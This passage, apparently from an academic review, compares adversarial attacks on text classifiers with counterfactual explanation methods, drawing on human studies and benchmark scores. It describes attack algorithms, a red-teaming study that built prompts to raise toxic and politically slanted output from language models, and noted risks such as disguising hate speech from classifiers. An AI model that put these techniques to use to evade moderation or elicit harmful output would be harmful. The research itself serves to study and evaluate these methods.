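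CLOSS also uses Shapley values, which divide credit among things that work together. Suppose replacements A and B each raise the probability of the target label by 0.1 alone, and by 0.6 together. A adds 0.1 if it is made first and 0.5 if it is made second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. A search that scored A only on its own might have discarded it.

McAleese and Keane gave HotFlip and CLOSS the same search settings. Each kept a beam of 15 texts, considered 30 candidates per position and could change at most 30% of the tokens. The main difference between the attack and the explanation method was therefore the source of the candidates. For the film review, a language model asked to fill the gap in "I ___ him in this film" would probably suggest "hated" well before "cherished". For "I loved ___ in this film", it would rank "her" near the top. CLOSS would therefore avoid most garbled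 edits but could still return "her", because it doesn't check the true label. Pope and Fern say that future work will adapt CLOSS to "adversarial and black box settings".

One objection is that the source of the words matters because it determines which edits a reader sees. McAleese and Keane say that attacks generally do not try to make natural changes, and that HotFlip chooses replacements without regard to plausibility. That criticism applies to HotFlip, but some later attacks do take plausibility into account.

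### An attack that values fluency

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduced GBDA in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. It searches for a set of probabilities over texts rather than one edited text. No word lies between "loved" and "hated", but the probability of "loved" in that position can fall smoothly from 0.9 to 0.6 while that of "hated" rises. GBDA can therefore follow gradients, and it draws actual texts from the probabilities.

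GBDA minimises a loss with three terms. One rewards classifier errors, another penalises high perplexity, and the third penalises changes in meaning from the original text, as estimated by a similarity score called BERTScore. This is the familiar optimisation problem with a plausibility penalty added. In an example from Guo and colleagues, GBDA makes a classifier label a story about Turkey's bid to join the European Union as business news. With the perplexity penalty, the altered story mentions the "eurozone Union" and accession talks with Barcelona. Without it, the story contains the non-words "Thecom" and "accessrage". The first version reads better, but it no longer reports the same event as the original. GBDA can only replace tokens, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this may make its texts less natural.

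MiCE, the explanation method of Ross and colleagues, produces fluent text in a different way. It starts with T5, a language model that fills gaps in text, and trains it further on the classifier's task. This training hides the words that most influence the classifier, again judged by gradients, and T5 learns to restore them from the remaining text and the label. To explain a decision, MiCE hides the influential words in the new text, replaces the original label with a different target label, and has T5 fill the gaps.

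MiCE then looks for the smallest share of the text it needs to hide, using repeated halving with a maximum of 55%. If hiding 27.5% is enough to change the label, it tries about 14%, and if not, about 41%. At each level it generates 15 versions of each current text, and a beam search carries the best three into the next round. This takes about 15 seconds for a typical film review. Ross and colleagues concede that the computation required keeps them from finding strictly minimal edits, meaning edits in which no part would change the label alone.

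| Method | Built to | How it chooses edits | Where new words come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | attack | gradients, beam search | whole vocabulary |
| CLOSS | explain | gradients, Shapley values, beam search | language model |
| GBDA | attack | gradients, with penalties for poor fluency and changed meaning | whole vocabulary |
| MiCE | explain | gradients, beam search, fewest hidden words | language model given the target label |

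None of the four includes a check on how a human reader would label the edited text. Ross and colleagues give an example in which MiCE flips a classifier's prediction for a favourable film review from positive to negative by changing the rating in the text from 7/10 to 4/10. They describe the edited review as "overwhelmingly positive". Many readers would still label it positive, which would make it an adversarial example produced by an explanation method. It is also a useful explanation, since it suggests that the classifier may ignore the rest of a review that contains a score.

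Even so, GBDA and MiCE favour different edits. GBDA's similarity penalty is meant to keep the original meaning, so it discourages edits that change the true label. MiCE gives its language model the target label, which makes such edits more likely. If the target is negative, a model that has seen many negative reviews will tend to fill the gap in "I ___ him in this film" with something negative. Ross and colleagues found that edits changed 17% of the words in a film review when the model was given the label and 37% when it was not. This is the strongest argument for treating the two problems separately, because the difference is built into the programs.

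Ross and colleagues argue that attacks are meant to cause erroneous label changes, whereas the changes caused by their own method, MiCE, may be correct or erroneous, and that current attacks therefore "cannot be used to generate contrastive edits". This does not follow, because their definition of a contrastive edit requires only that the edited text get the target label, which an attack can achieve. However, an attack restricted to paraphrases, like PWWS as published, will miss many of the edits that MiCE can find. They also accept that MiCE can itself be used for attacks, and warn that someone could use it to disguise hate speech from a classifier.

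### Benchmarks with room for attacks

In *CEval*, a benchmark for counterfactual text, Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2024) define counterfactual generation as producing a new text that changes the model's prediction while differing as little as possible from the original. They call this definition inclusive and state that it covers adversarial attacks. They also sort methods by technique, which puts the attack GBDA in the same group as the explanation method CounterfactualGAN, because both learn probabilities from which they draw new texts.

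Nguyen and colleagues chose methods by three criteria, none of which concerned a method's purpose. The code had to be available and reproducible, and the method had to work on many classification tasks without special instructions, which ruled out Polyjuice and Tailor. They also preferred methods with access to the classifier, but did not require it. They chose MiCE, GBDA, another mask-and-fill method called CREST, and the language model LLAMA-2 with a simple prompt.

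Yet they consider purpose, or something close to it, when they explain why they include GBDA. They write that earlier attacks concentrated on changing the label without regard to text quality, whereas GBDA tries to produce more natural text. By that standard, they would probably have excluded HotFlip. Of the twelve candidates they list, only GBDA was designed as an attack. Their definition admits every attack that makes small changes, but they selected methods using much the same plausibility test that Gilo and Markovitch use to argue for exclusion.

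Nguyen and colleagues also say the benchmark evaluates text only "for explanation tasks", but their definition describes a kind of edit, and an edit can meet it without explaining anything. A broad definition is reasonable for a library that others will extend, but a high rank would not show that an explanation is good without further evidence, such as a test with readers. Nguyen and colleagues recognise that someone might use the benchmark to choose a method for getting past a fake-news detector, though they think most of the risk would come from the methods themselves.

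McAleese and Keane give a simpler reason for including an attack such as HotFlip. It makes small edits that change the model's output, so researchers can use it to generate counterfactuals, whatever its original purpose. Early researchers also used attacks because they had few other baselines for text. Pope and Fern, for instance, compared CLOSS with two attacks, HotFlip and TextFooler.

The shortage of methods to compare has eased. McAleese and Keane's study includes four methods besides HotFlip, and Nguyen and colleagues had eleven candidates besides GBDA. An attack can still serve as a minimal baseline, since an explanation method that produces no better text than HotFlip has gained little from its language model. But a baseline does not have to be an explanation, and researchers routinely compare methods with random choices without treating those choices as explanations.

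Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart's survey, *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, goes furthest towards merging the categories. It describes attacks as a prominent way to generate contrastive examples, which are texts minimally edited to change a prediction. It notes that attacks, unlike most other ways of generating such examples, depend on the particular model. The survey broadly defines an interpretability method as any approach that "extracts insights into a mechanism" of a language system. Attacks fit this definition because a successful one reveals something about the model, even if only that an extra space can change its answer.

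However, the survey defines an explanation more narrowly, as something that must also communicate the insight to the people concerned in terms they can understand. For instance, computing a score for each word is interpretability, and it becomes explanation when the scores are presented with guidance on how to read them. Someone who wants to keep attacks out of explanation benchmarks can accept everything Calderon and Reichart say about attacks and still appeal to the survey's narrower definition. Calderon and Reichart also report that researchers mostly use contrastive examples, and attacks in particular, to create training data or to probe models for harmful behaviour.

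They had a language model classify about 2,000 papers on interpretability. For 2023 and 2024, attacks accounted for roughly 5% of the papers within language processing and at most 1.2% of those in other fields, where people are more likely to want an explanation than a better model. But counterfactuals were about as rare in those other fields, at no more than 1.7%, so the figures do not show that users prefer one method to the other.

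### The same words for explaining and testing

If attacks and explanations were one problem, a single result should be useful for both. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, come close to testing this directly. They extend the word-removal method, which Provost developed with Martens, to language models that write free text. These models don't output a label that could be flipped, so a second model classifies the text, for example as toxic or not. Because the same prompt can produce different outputs, they run it many times and measure how often the output is classified as toxic.

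An explanation is then a minimal set of prompt words that, when hidden, brings the rate below a chosen threshold. LLaMA, an open model from Meta, wrote something toxic in 9 of 100 runs on a prompt about the news site Breitbart and the Confederate flag. Hiding "Bannon" reduced the count to 0. Hiding "Under" did too, though a reader would find that harder to make sense of.

Goethals and colleagues then used the explanations for red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. They had another language model write new prompts, each built on five words taken either from the explanations or from the prompts that had most often produced toxic text. A smaller model, OLMo, gave toxic answers 3.0% of the time to prompts built from the explanations and 2.3% of the time to those built from earlier prompts, compared with 0.6% for ordinary prompts from the dataset. But with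 100 samples of each and standard deviations of about 15 percentage points, the difference between the first two rates could easily be chance.

Their results on political leaning are stronger. They explained why certain news headlines led the models to write right-leaning articles, and collected the 20 words that appeared most often in the explanations relative to their frequency in the headlines. They then picked 100 new headlines containing as many of those words as possible. OLMo's articles leaned right 49.8% of the time for these headlines and 38.3% for randomly chosen ones, a statistically significant difference. Replacing the 20 words with synonyms lowered the figure to 31.4%. They could therefore use the same list of words to explain past outputs, predict which new inputs would bring out the behaviour, and reduce it.

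This is good evidence that explaining and testing can draw on the same information, but weaker evidence that they need the same edits. The explanations hide words in an existing prompt, while another model wrote the red-teaming prompts from scratch. These experiments also have no true labels, so a toxic answer is unwelcome but not a misclassification, and the prompts that produce one are not adversarial examples in the sense used for text classifiers.

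Goethals and colleagues also distinguish correct explanations from useful ones. They consider theirs correct because hiding the words changes the model's behaviour, and say that usefulness depends on who wants the explanation and why. A red team only needs prompts that work, so "under" may be a good word to give it, but a manager who wants to know why the system wrote something offensive would probably learn more from "Bannon".

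## Do attacks on text leave its meaning unchanged?

Attackers intend to leave a text's true label unchanged. Since 2020, several groups have shown attacked texts to readers, and a sizeable minority of the edits changed the label readers gave. The strictest rule for excluding attacks, in the survey by Wang, Qiu and colleagues, assumes that attacks don't change the true label.

### Why text is harder than images

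In images, limiting the size of a change usually protects the true label, because a panda still looks like a panda if every pixel changes by an amount too small to see. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that text has no such limit. Adding "not" to a sentence is a tiny edit, but it can reverse the sentiment. If attackers were allowed to change the true label, attacking a sentiment classifier would be trivial, because a program could replace "amazing" with "awful" and count the classifier's new answer as an error.

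Because readers can see most edits to text, *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) defines a successful attack by the rules it follows. Depending on the attacker's situation, the edited text may have to keep the original meaning, avoid new grammatical errors, overlap heavily with the original, or look unaltered to a reader.

An edit can change a text's meaning without changing its true label, and vice versa. In the film review, "I loved her in this film" and "I loved him in this film" are about different people, but both are positive. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label. The argument for leaving attacks out depends only on the label staying the same. Some of the best-known human studies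 asked about meaning, which is usually a harder test to pass.

### Goal, transformation, constraints, search

TextAttack, an open-source library with versions of 16 published attacks, divides every attack into four parts:

- The *goal function* determines whether the attack has succeeded, usually by checking whether the classifier's label is now wrong.
- The *transformation* generates possible edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
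- The *constraints* rule out edits that change too many words, say, or that make the text too different from the original.
- The *search method* determines which edits to try, and in what order.

TextFooler, an attack from 2019, would start on the film review by removing each word in turn to see how much the classifier's score changes. It would probably find that "loved" matters most. The transformation then proposes the 50 words most similar to "loved", and the constraints discard any that are the wrong part of speech or fail a similarity test. If one of the remaining words changes the classifier's label, the attack ends. Otherwise the search keeps a replacement and moves on to the next most important word.

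None of the four parts checks the true label of the edited text. The goal function compares the classifier's new prediction with the correct label for the original text, and the attack relies on its constraints to keep that label correct.

Most similarity tests use embeddings, which represent a word or sentence as a list of numbers. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists, treated as vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and negative if they point in broadly opposite directions. Ordinary word embeddings often put antonyms close together, because words like "loved" and "hated" appear in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler uses "counter-fitted" embeddings, which are adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart.

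Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, list the settings of four well-known attacks, which differ enormously.

| Attack | Where new words come from | Main limits on meaning |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 nearest words in counter-fitted embeddings | word similarity at least 0.5, sentence similarity at least 0.878 |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms | none beyond the synonym list |
| BERT-Attack | 48 suggestions from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.2, at most 40% of words replaced |
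| BAE | 50 suggestions from BERT | sentence similarity at least 0.936 |

Looser constraints make an attack look stronger. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than an earlier attack, GeneticAttack, but when Morris and colleagues gave both the same constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded slightly more often. TextAttack's documentation warns against comparing published attacks directly for this reason.

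### How an antonym gets through

Most common words have several senses, so a listed synonym may not fit the sentence. For "recommend" in "I highly recommend it", WordNet offers "commend" under the right sense and "urge" under a different one. PWWS doesn't distinguish between senses. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 words that PWWS had replaced in news stories and found that only about 20% of the replacements were synonyms in the right sense, while about 75% were synonyms in some other sense. Software rather than people identified the senses, so the figures are approximate. A replacement in the wrong sense doesn't necessarily make the label wrong. For example, "I highly urge it" is bad English but still sounds favourable.

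Antonyms are a more serious problem, and a sentence-level test can miss them. Suppose that embeddings have only two numbers, and that a sentence's embedding is the sum of its words' embeddings. Let "loved" be (0.6, 0.8) and "hated" be (0.6, −0.8), so that they agree on the first number and have opposite signs on the second. Both have length 1, so their cosine similarity is 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, and any sensible word-level test would reject the swap. Now let the other five words of the film review add up to (5, 0). The two reviews become (5.6, 0.8) and (5.6, −0.8), and their similarity is

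(31.36 − 0.64) / (31.36 + 0.64) = 0.96

That score is above BAE's threshold of 0.936, and BAE has no word-level test. In a longer review, the one changed word would affect the score even less.

Real sentence encoders are more sophisticated, but they make similar mistakes. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, describes a classifier that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. It correctly predicted that "Two men are sitting down" follows from "Two bearded men sit side by side". When an edit changed the first sentence to "Two women are standing down", the classifier correctly switched to "contradiction". The Universal Sentence Encoder, which many attacks use, gave the original and edited sentences a similarity of 0.93. An attack with a similarity threshold below 0.93 would have accepted the edit and recorded the classifier's correct answer as an error. Morris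 calls this a second-order adversarial example, because the edit fooled the similarity model instead of the classifier.

Chiang and Lee found that replacing words with antonyms lowered this encoder's similarity scores about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even random common words mostly left the score above 0.8, and attacks often set their minimum score at around 0.85 or lower. Counter-fitted word embeddings did much better, separating antonyms almost perfectly from synonyms that matched the original word's sense. Antonyms are therefore most likely to get through in attacks like BERT-Attack and BAE, which take replacement words from a language model and check similarity only for the whole sentence.

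Morris found genuine adversarial examples more than twice as often as second-order ones. But the second-order search used antonyms to fool the similarity model, so the comparison shows how easily that model can be fooled, not how often ordinary attacks fool it. Morris also tested BERTScore, the similarity measure used in GBDA, and found it less reliable than the Universal Sentence Encoder for all nine classifiers.

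### What readers thought of the edits

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler and claimed that it preserves a text's meaning, its grammar and the label people give it. Morris and colleagues tested the claim about meaning on 100 successful edits for each combination of attack and dataset. They showed crowd workers the original and edited texts with the differences highlighted, and collected ten ratings per pair on whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one of TextFooler's edits, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

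They suspect that earlier studies got better results by asking whether two texts were "similar", since people tend to say yes when most of the words match.

They then raised TextFooler's similarity limits to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average rating rose to about 4, but the success rate on single-sentence film reviews fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. One edit that passed these checks changed "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" to "Skip the films…", which turned the classifier's answer from negative to positive. Attacks on text can therefore keep the meaning, but they succeed far less often when they have to. Part of the drop occurs because the new limits also reject some swaps that readers accept.

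Hauser and colleagues were more critical, estimating that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve meaning. They asked crowd workers to rate 100 single-word swaps from each attack in context, then estimated how often every swap in an edited text would be acceptable. For TextFooler, 24% of swaps scored above 5 on a seven-point scale. If an attack makes three swaps, the chance that all three are acceptable is therefore about 0.24³, or 1.4%. This estimate assumes that swaps are independent, and it rejects a whole text if even one swap is poor. It is also weak evidence about whether the true label changed, since a review can contain several clumsy synonyms and still be obviously positive.

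Studies that asked readers to label the texts give more moderate figures. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of restaurant and other business reviews edited by the attacks, without showing them the originals. For the stronger version of HotFlip they tested, 57% of answers matched the original sentiment, 27% gave the opposite, and the rest were "cannot tell". The matching and opposite shares were 69% and 21% for TextFooler, and 86% and 6% for unedited reviews. Xu and colleagues conclude that the attacks partly "cheat" by reversing the sentiment, but the percentages are rough because each condition had only 50 texts.

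In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) built a test set using 14 attack methods and reported that around 90% of the examples the attacks generated change the meaning or mislead human annotators. That figure overstates what the annotators found, because automatic filters had already removed 60–80% of the examples for not also fooling two other models or for changing too many words. Of the rest, 30–40% failed because fewer than four of five annotators agreed on a label, and 20–30% because the annotators' label differed from the original one.

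In the largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) showed 378 people a total of more than 3,000 short reviews, some original and some edited by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unedited texts and 71.9% of the edited ones. The number of words changed had no detectable effect on how often they gave the original label, as one would expect if a single word can reverse a review's meaning.

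The 28% of edited texts that participants labelled differently includes ordinary mistakes, since they also got 11% of the originals wrong. If q is the share of edits that really changed the true label, and people read edited texts as reliably as originals, then

0.888 × (1 − q) + 0.112 × q = 0.719

which makes q about 22%. This is probably an overestimate, because participants found the edited texts less clear (2.60 out of 4, against 3.44), and some of their answers must reflect confusion rather than a new meaning.

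The attacks also differ widely, which the average does not show. The table compares Hauser and colleagues' figures for single swaps with Dyrmishi and colleagues' figures for whole texts.

| Attack | Swaps that readers said kept the meaning (Hauser and colleagues) | Edited texts that readers gave the original label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 24% | 86% |
| PWWS | 13% | 75% |
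| BERT-Attack | 7% | 71% |
| BAE | 3% | 55% |

The two studies rank the attacks in the same order, but the figures in the second column are much more favorable to the attacks. Reviews edited by TextFooler kept their labels almost as often as unedited reviews did, so the true-label argument is largely right for that attack. It fails badly for BAE, where the same calculation suggests that about 43% of edits changed the true label.

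BAE and CLARE, which both take their words from a language model, seem to have produced a fair number of intelligible reviews with the opposite sentiment. Both scored 55%, and participants rated their texts joint worst at preserving the original meaning. People probably weren't just guessing at gibberish, because participants rated BAE's texts about as clear as the average attack's and CLARE's as clearer than average.

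Attacks also don't hide their changes well. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, participants who hadn't seen the originals suspected that a computer had altered 60% of the edited texts, compared with 21% of the unedited ones. This weakens the argument that attacks can't explain decisions because their changes are hidden. The study covered only word replacements in English reviews of up to 50 words, and people may notice less in longer texts.

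### Edits that language models write or check

The attacks in those studies mostly date from 2018 to 2020. Attackers can now ask a large language model to rewrite a text, but their aim has not changed. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) still defines an adversarial text as one that keeps its meaning and gets the wrong label. Automatic scores remain common. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) scores each attack by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure whether the label changed and how similar the meaning and spelling are. An edit that flips the label by changing one digit in a factual claim, with similarities of 0.9 for meaning and 0.95 for spelling, scores 0.86, even if the change makes a true claim false.

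Preserving meaning is hard in fact-checking. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) describes an attack that did well on automatic scores. When people checked a sample of its fact-checking edits, they found that 7% preserved the meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The language model that supplied the replacements may be the cause, according to the paper, because it sometimes proposed antonyms. These results may be unusually bad because they come from one attack, aimed mostly at a classifier trained to resist attacks. *Q-FAKER* (2025), which also generates its edits with a language model, reports that four human evaluators found the meaning well preserved.

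Whole-text rewriting by a newer model seems to preserve meaning better. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, had people and the language model Llama 3.3 rewrite personal stories to fool a lie detector. A separate group of 349 raters judged whether each version followed realistically from a three-sentence summary of the story. They rated the model's rewrites about as highly as the originals and the human rewrites lower, and the researchers discarded the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites. However, a rewrite could change many details and still fit such a short summary. The study also can't show whether the rewrites kept their true labels in the sense used for film reviews, because readers are barely better than chance at telling lies from truth.

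Researchers also increasingly use language models to check edits. *LBA* (2026) had GPT-4o assess whether attacks on film reviews succeeded by altering the meaning. The new attack scored 66%, where higher is better, and four earlier ones scored between 61% and 66%. The value of such checks depends on how well they match human judgement. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), two people and a language model judged whether 150 edits kept the meaning. Agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect, was 0.68 and 0.64 between the model and each person, and 0.63 between the two people. The model was thus about as good as a second human judge, though people often disagree on this question.

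Other checks have been less reassuring. *SPARTA* (2025) compared its language-model judge with hand labels for 310 pairs of original and edited prompts, including some from GBDA. The judge too often accepted edits that were not paraphrases, and most of its errors were among the pairs it had given the top score.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tests the opposite kind of edit, one meant to change the true label. Crowd workers had rewritten reviews to change the opinion of the food or the service, and five other people had labelled the results. Two language models then judged 529 of these edits, including 89 that had failed to make the intended change according to most of the human labellers. Requiring both models to approve an edit removed 84% of the failures but also half of the good edits, which raised the share of correct edits from 83% to 94%. A strict check by language models can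 therefore improve a dataset, but it gives a poor estimate of how many of the original edits were sound.

### Failed attacks and accidental ones

Suppose BAE replaces "loved" with "hated" in the film review, and the classifier changes its answer to negative. The attack has failed, because the new answer is correct. But the edit is still a good counterfactual, and it belongs with the label-changing edits in the earlier four-way table.

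Not every failed attack is so useful. The 30% of BeamAttack edits that are nonsensical would explain little. The "motorbike" edit is a mixed case. Many readers would agree that a "baffling" and "sappy" film sounds worse than a "riveting" and "romantic" one, so the edit shows that the classifier responds to words that people respond to as well. But changing "ride" to "motorbike" only adds confusion, and someone reading the edit as an explanation might think the classifier treats "motorbike" as a negative word.

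The reverse happens too, as with MiCE's change from 7/10 to 4/10. Even people who try to change the true label sometimes fail, as the 89 unsuccessful rewrites show. If a classifier labelled the original correctly but gave one of those rewrites a different label, that rewrite would be an unintended adversarial example.

How a method chooses its words is a better guide to its output than whether its makers called it an attack. BAE and CLARE, whose edits changed readers' labels most often, get their candidate words from a language model, as the explanation method CLOSS does. TextFooler checks each new word against the old one and seldom changes the true label. But knowing the method only tells us how likely an edit is to change the label. By the estimate above, about four in ten of BAE's edits would count as label-changing counterfactuals and the rest as adversarial examples, and the only way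 to tell them apart is to check the edited texts.

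## What happens when attacks are scored as explainers

At least three published experiments have scored attacks alongside methods built to explain text classifiers. In each experiment, an attack came first on at least one score, but never on all of them.

| Experiment | Texts | Attacks | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robeer and colleagues (2021) | tweets, SST-2, SNLI | TextFooler, PWWS+ | CounterfactualGAN, word deletion, random words refilled by BERT |
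| McAleese and Keane (2024) | 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and QNLI | HotFlip | CLOSS, Polyjuice, two versions of FIZLE |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2024) | 488 IMDB reviews, SNLI | GBDA | MiCE, CREST, LLAMA-2, human edits |

SST-2 contains single sentences from film reviews, and IMDB contains whole reviews. An SNLI classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A QNLI classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. PWWS+ is the version of PWWS that may also use antonyms. FIZLE prompts a language model (here GPT-4-Turbo) to write the edit.

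Most of the classifiers were versions of BERT, and the rest were older or simpler models. None was a large language model of the kind now in common use.

### Changing the model's answer

Nguyen and colleagues also scored edits by crowd workers, who had rewritten the same texts to change the true label without access to the classifier.

| | MiCE, IMDB | GBDA, IMDB | Crowd, IMDB | MiCE, SNLI | GBDA, SNLI | Crowd, SNLI |
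|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (higher is better) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Probability change (higher) | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Perplexity (lower) | 62.1 | 84.1 | 52.4 | 160 | 143 | 72.1 |
| Tokens changed (lower) | 38.5 | 46.1 | 25.0 | 5.64 | 4.85 | 4.06 |
| Text quality, 1 to 5 (higher) | 2.77 | 2.30 | 2.93 | 3.33 | 2.16 | 3.58 |

On SNLI, the attack GBDA beat the explanation method MiCE on every measure except text quality, where it scored much worse. On IMDB, it beat MiCE only on probability change.

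GBDA also flipped more labels than the crowd workers did on both datasets, but this is weak evidence that it produced better counterfactuals. A good classifier should change its answer when a crowd worker reverses a text's meaning, so Nguyen and colleagues take the workers' lower flip rates as a sign of the classifier's limitations. In one example, a reviewer complains that a film misuses quantum mechanics. A crowd worker added a closing sentence that called the film great and recommended it to everyone, and the classifier still answered "negative". GBDA got a "positive" by, among other changes, replacing "stupid" with "beautiful" and "quantum mechanics" with "experimental depression". The crowd worker's edit counts as a failure, but a developer can learn from it that an outright recommendation isn't enough to change this classifier's answer.

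Flip rate also doesn't measure whether the new label is right. In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) used FIZLE with five language models to rewrite SST-2 sentences. Depending on the language model, a BERT classifier gave a new label to 72% to 86% of the edits, while human readers did so for 42% to 67%. The human figures are rough because they rest on 45 edits per model, but the gap was about 20 points or more for every model. This suggests that a fair number of the edits that changed BERT's label are adversarial examples, although FIZLE was not designed as an attack.

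Attacks do not always have the highest flip rate. McAleese and Keane expected HotFlip to change labels reliably with small edits and to produce unnatural text. Its text was unnatural on both datasets, as they expected, but on SST-2 it changed only 63% of the labels, compared with 96% for CLOSS.

| | HotFlip | CLOSS | Polyjuice | FIZLE-naive | FIZLE-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate, SST-2 (higher is better) | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
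| Flip rate, QNLI (higher) | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to original, SST-2 (higher) | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Similarity to original, QNLI (higher) | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Perplexity, SST-2 (lower) | 653 | 489 | 139 | 277 | 312 |
| Perplexity, QNLI (lower) | 132 | 102 | 80 | 69 | 80 |

HotFlip could choose from the whole vocabulary, so its low flip rate is surprising. CLOSS's use of Shapley values may explain some of the difference.

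Nguyen and colleagues introduced probability change because flip rate scores an edit that almost flips the label the same as one that comes nowhere close. Probability change is the average rise in the probability that the classifier gives to the target label. Suppose a classifier gives "I loved him in this film" a 2% probability of being negative. If one edit raises that to 55% and another raises it to 99%, both flip the label, but the first scores 0.53 and the second 0.97.

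The smallest edit that flips a label often lands just across the decision boundary, so scoring by probability change can penalise a method for stopping as soon as it succeeds. MiCE was the only method with a noticeable number of edits near the boundary, which is why it scored below GBDA despite flipping every IMDB label. Freiesleben noted that attackers often prefer to go well past the boundary, and this score rewards that.

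Robeer and colleagues set a harder test, which they call fidelity. They assigned each text a random target and measured how well the model's output for the edited text matched it. For labels they used F1, a score that balances false alarms against misses. On SST-2 with a BERT classifier, their own method, CounterfactualGAN, scored 0.90, word deletion 0.65, PWWS+ 0.63 and TextFooler 0.57. CounterfactualGAN had the best fidelity in six of the nine combinations of dataset and classifier, and TextFooler, PWWS+ and word deletion led in the other three. CounterfactualGAN had an advantage because it generated several candidates for each text and kept the one that came closest to the target.

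TextFooler scored very poorly on SNLI, between 0.24 and 0.32. SNLI has three labels, so a method that ignored the target label would score about a third. As published, TextFooler searches for any wrong label, so it is poorly suited to a test that requires a particular one.

### Small edits and visible ones

Edit distance favours a method that changes few words, whichever words they are. In one short IMDB review, the human editors and all the programs replaced "terrible" and "trash". GBDA's replacements were not always positive, and it also changed the number 17 to 30, which has nothing to do with whether the film was good. That extra swap adds one token to the distance, just as a useful swap would. MiCE changed too little, leaving "screwed up" in a review that was supposed to be positive, which kept its distance down.

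A small edit can also be less clear than a large one. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, the sample prompt asks for minimal changes to "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." The sample answer is "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." Turning the eleven-word original into this answer takes seven word changes, a normalised distance of 0.64. An attack that swapped "dull" for an obscure synonym would score 0.09 if it worked, but would tell the reader much less.

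Averages can also hide failures, because Nguyen and colleagues calculated distance only for edits that changed the label. Each method's average therefore covers a different set of texts, and a method that fails on difficult texts could look better at making small edits than one that succeeds on them. They give LLAMA-2's average distance on IMDB as 73.9 in their main results and 58.0 in a separate test at the same setting, perhaps because the second figure includes failed edits.

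Methods with similar edit distances can still make different edits. When Nguyen and colleagues compared the edited IMDB reviews with one another, MiCE's were the closest to the human versions. GBDA's were far from all the others, but so were those of CREST, an explanation method. CREST also scored slightly below GBDA on IMDB text quality (2.27 against 2.30) and changed far fewer labels (71% against 97%). The contrast between GBDA and MiCE is therefore weak evidence of a general difference between attacks and explanation methods.

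Some researchers measure similarity of meaning instead of counting words, but they disagree about whether higher or lower similarity is better. *iFlip* (2026) measures minimality by the cosine similarity between the two texts' embeddings, where higher is better. Robeer and colleagues' perceptibility score favors lower similarity. As a replacement for "loved", "cherished" would probably score better than "hated" on *iFlip*'s measure and worse on the perceptibility score. Only *iFlip*'s measure gives an advantage to attacks that work as intended.

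Attacks that do not work as intended can score well on perceptibility. CounterfactualGAN had the highest score in eight of the nine combinations, and TextFooler had the highest in the ninth. On SNLI, TextFooler scored 0.22 to 0.27, about twice as high as PWWS+ and word deletion, although its designers meant it to preserve meaning. In one edit, TextFooler turned a sentence about a man posing on a ski board with snow behind him into "a friend is parading on a slalom juries with blizzards in the wellspring". The score is high because the meaning changed, but a reader would struggle to say what the edit shows.

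### Text that scores well

GBDA's text-quality ratings were clearly worse than MiCE's, even though its perplexity on SNLI was lower, which should indicate more natural text. GBDA's search penalizes high perplexity, so it directly optimizes for this score. Dobiczek and colleagues found a similar mismatch with PPLM, which uses the language model GPT-2 to keep its text fluent. PPLM's average perplexity was 37, against 91 for Polyjuice and 101 for a third generator, RELITC, but human readers rated its text the least fluent of the three, and experts complained that it left sentences unfinished. PPLM still had the lowest perplexity when a different language model calculated it.

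A method can also lower perplexity by writing a new sentence instead of editing the original. On SST-2, Polyjuice had by far the lowest perplexity in McAleese and Keane's comparison, but its texts were the least similar to the originals and it changed only 35% of the labels. HotFlip's texts were the most similar to the originals and had the highest perplexity, presumably because its few replacements were odd.

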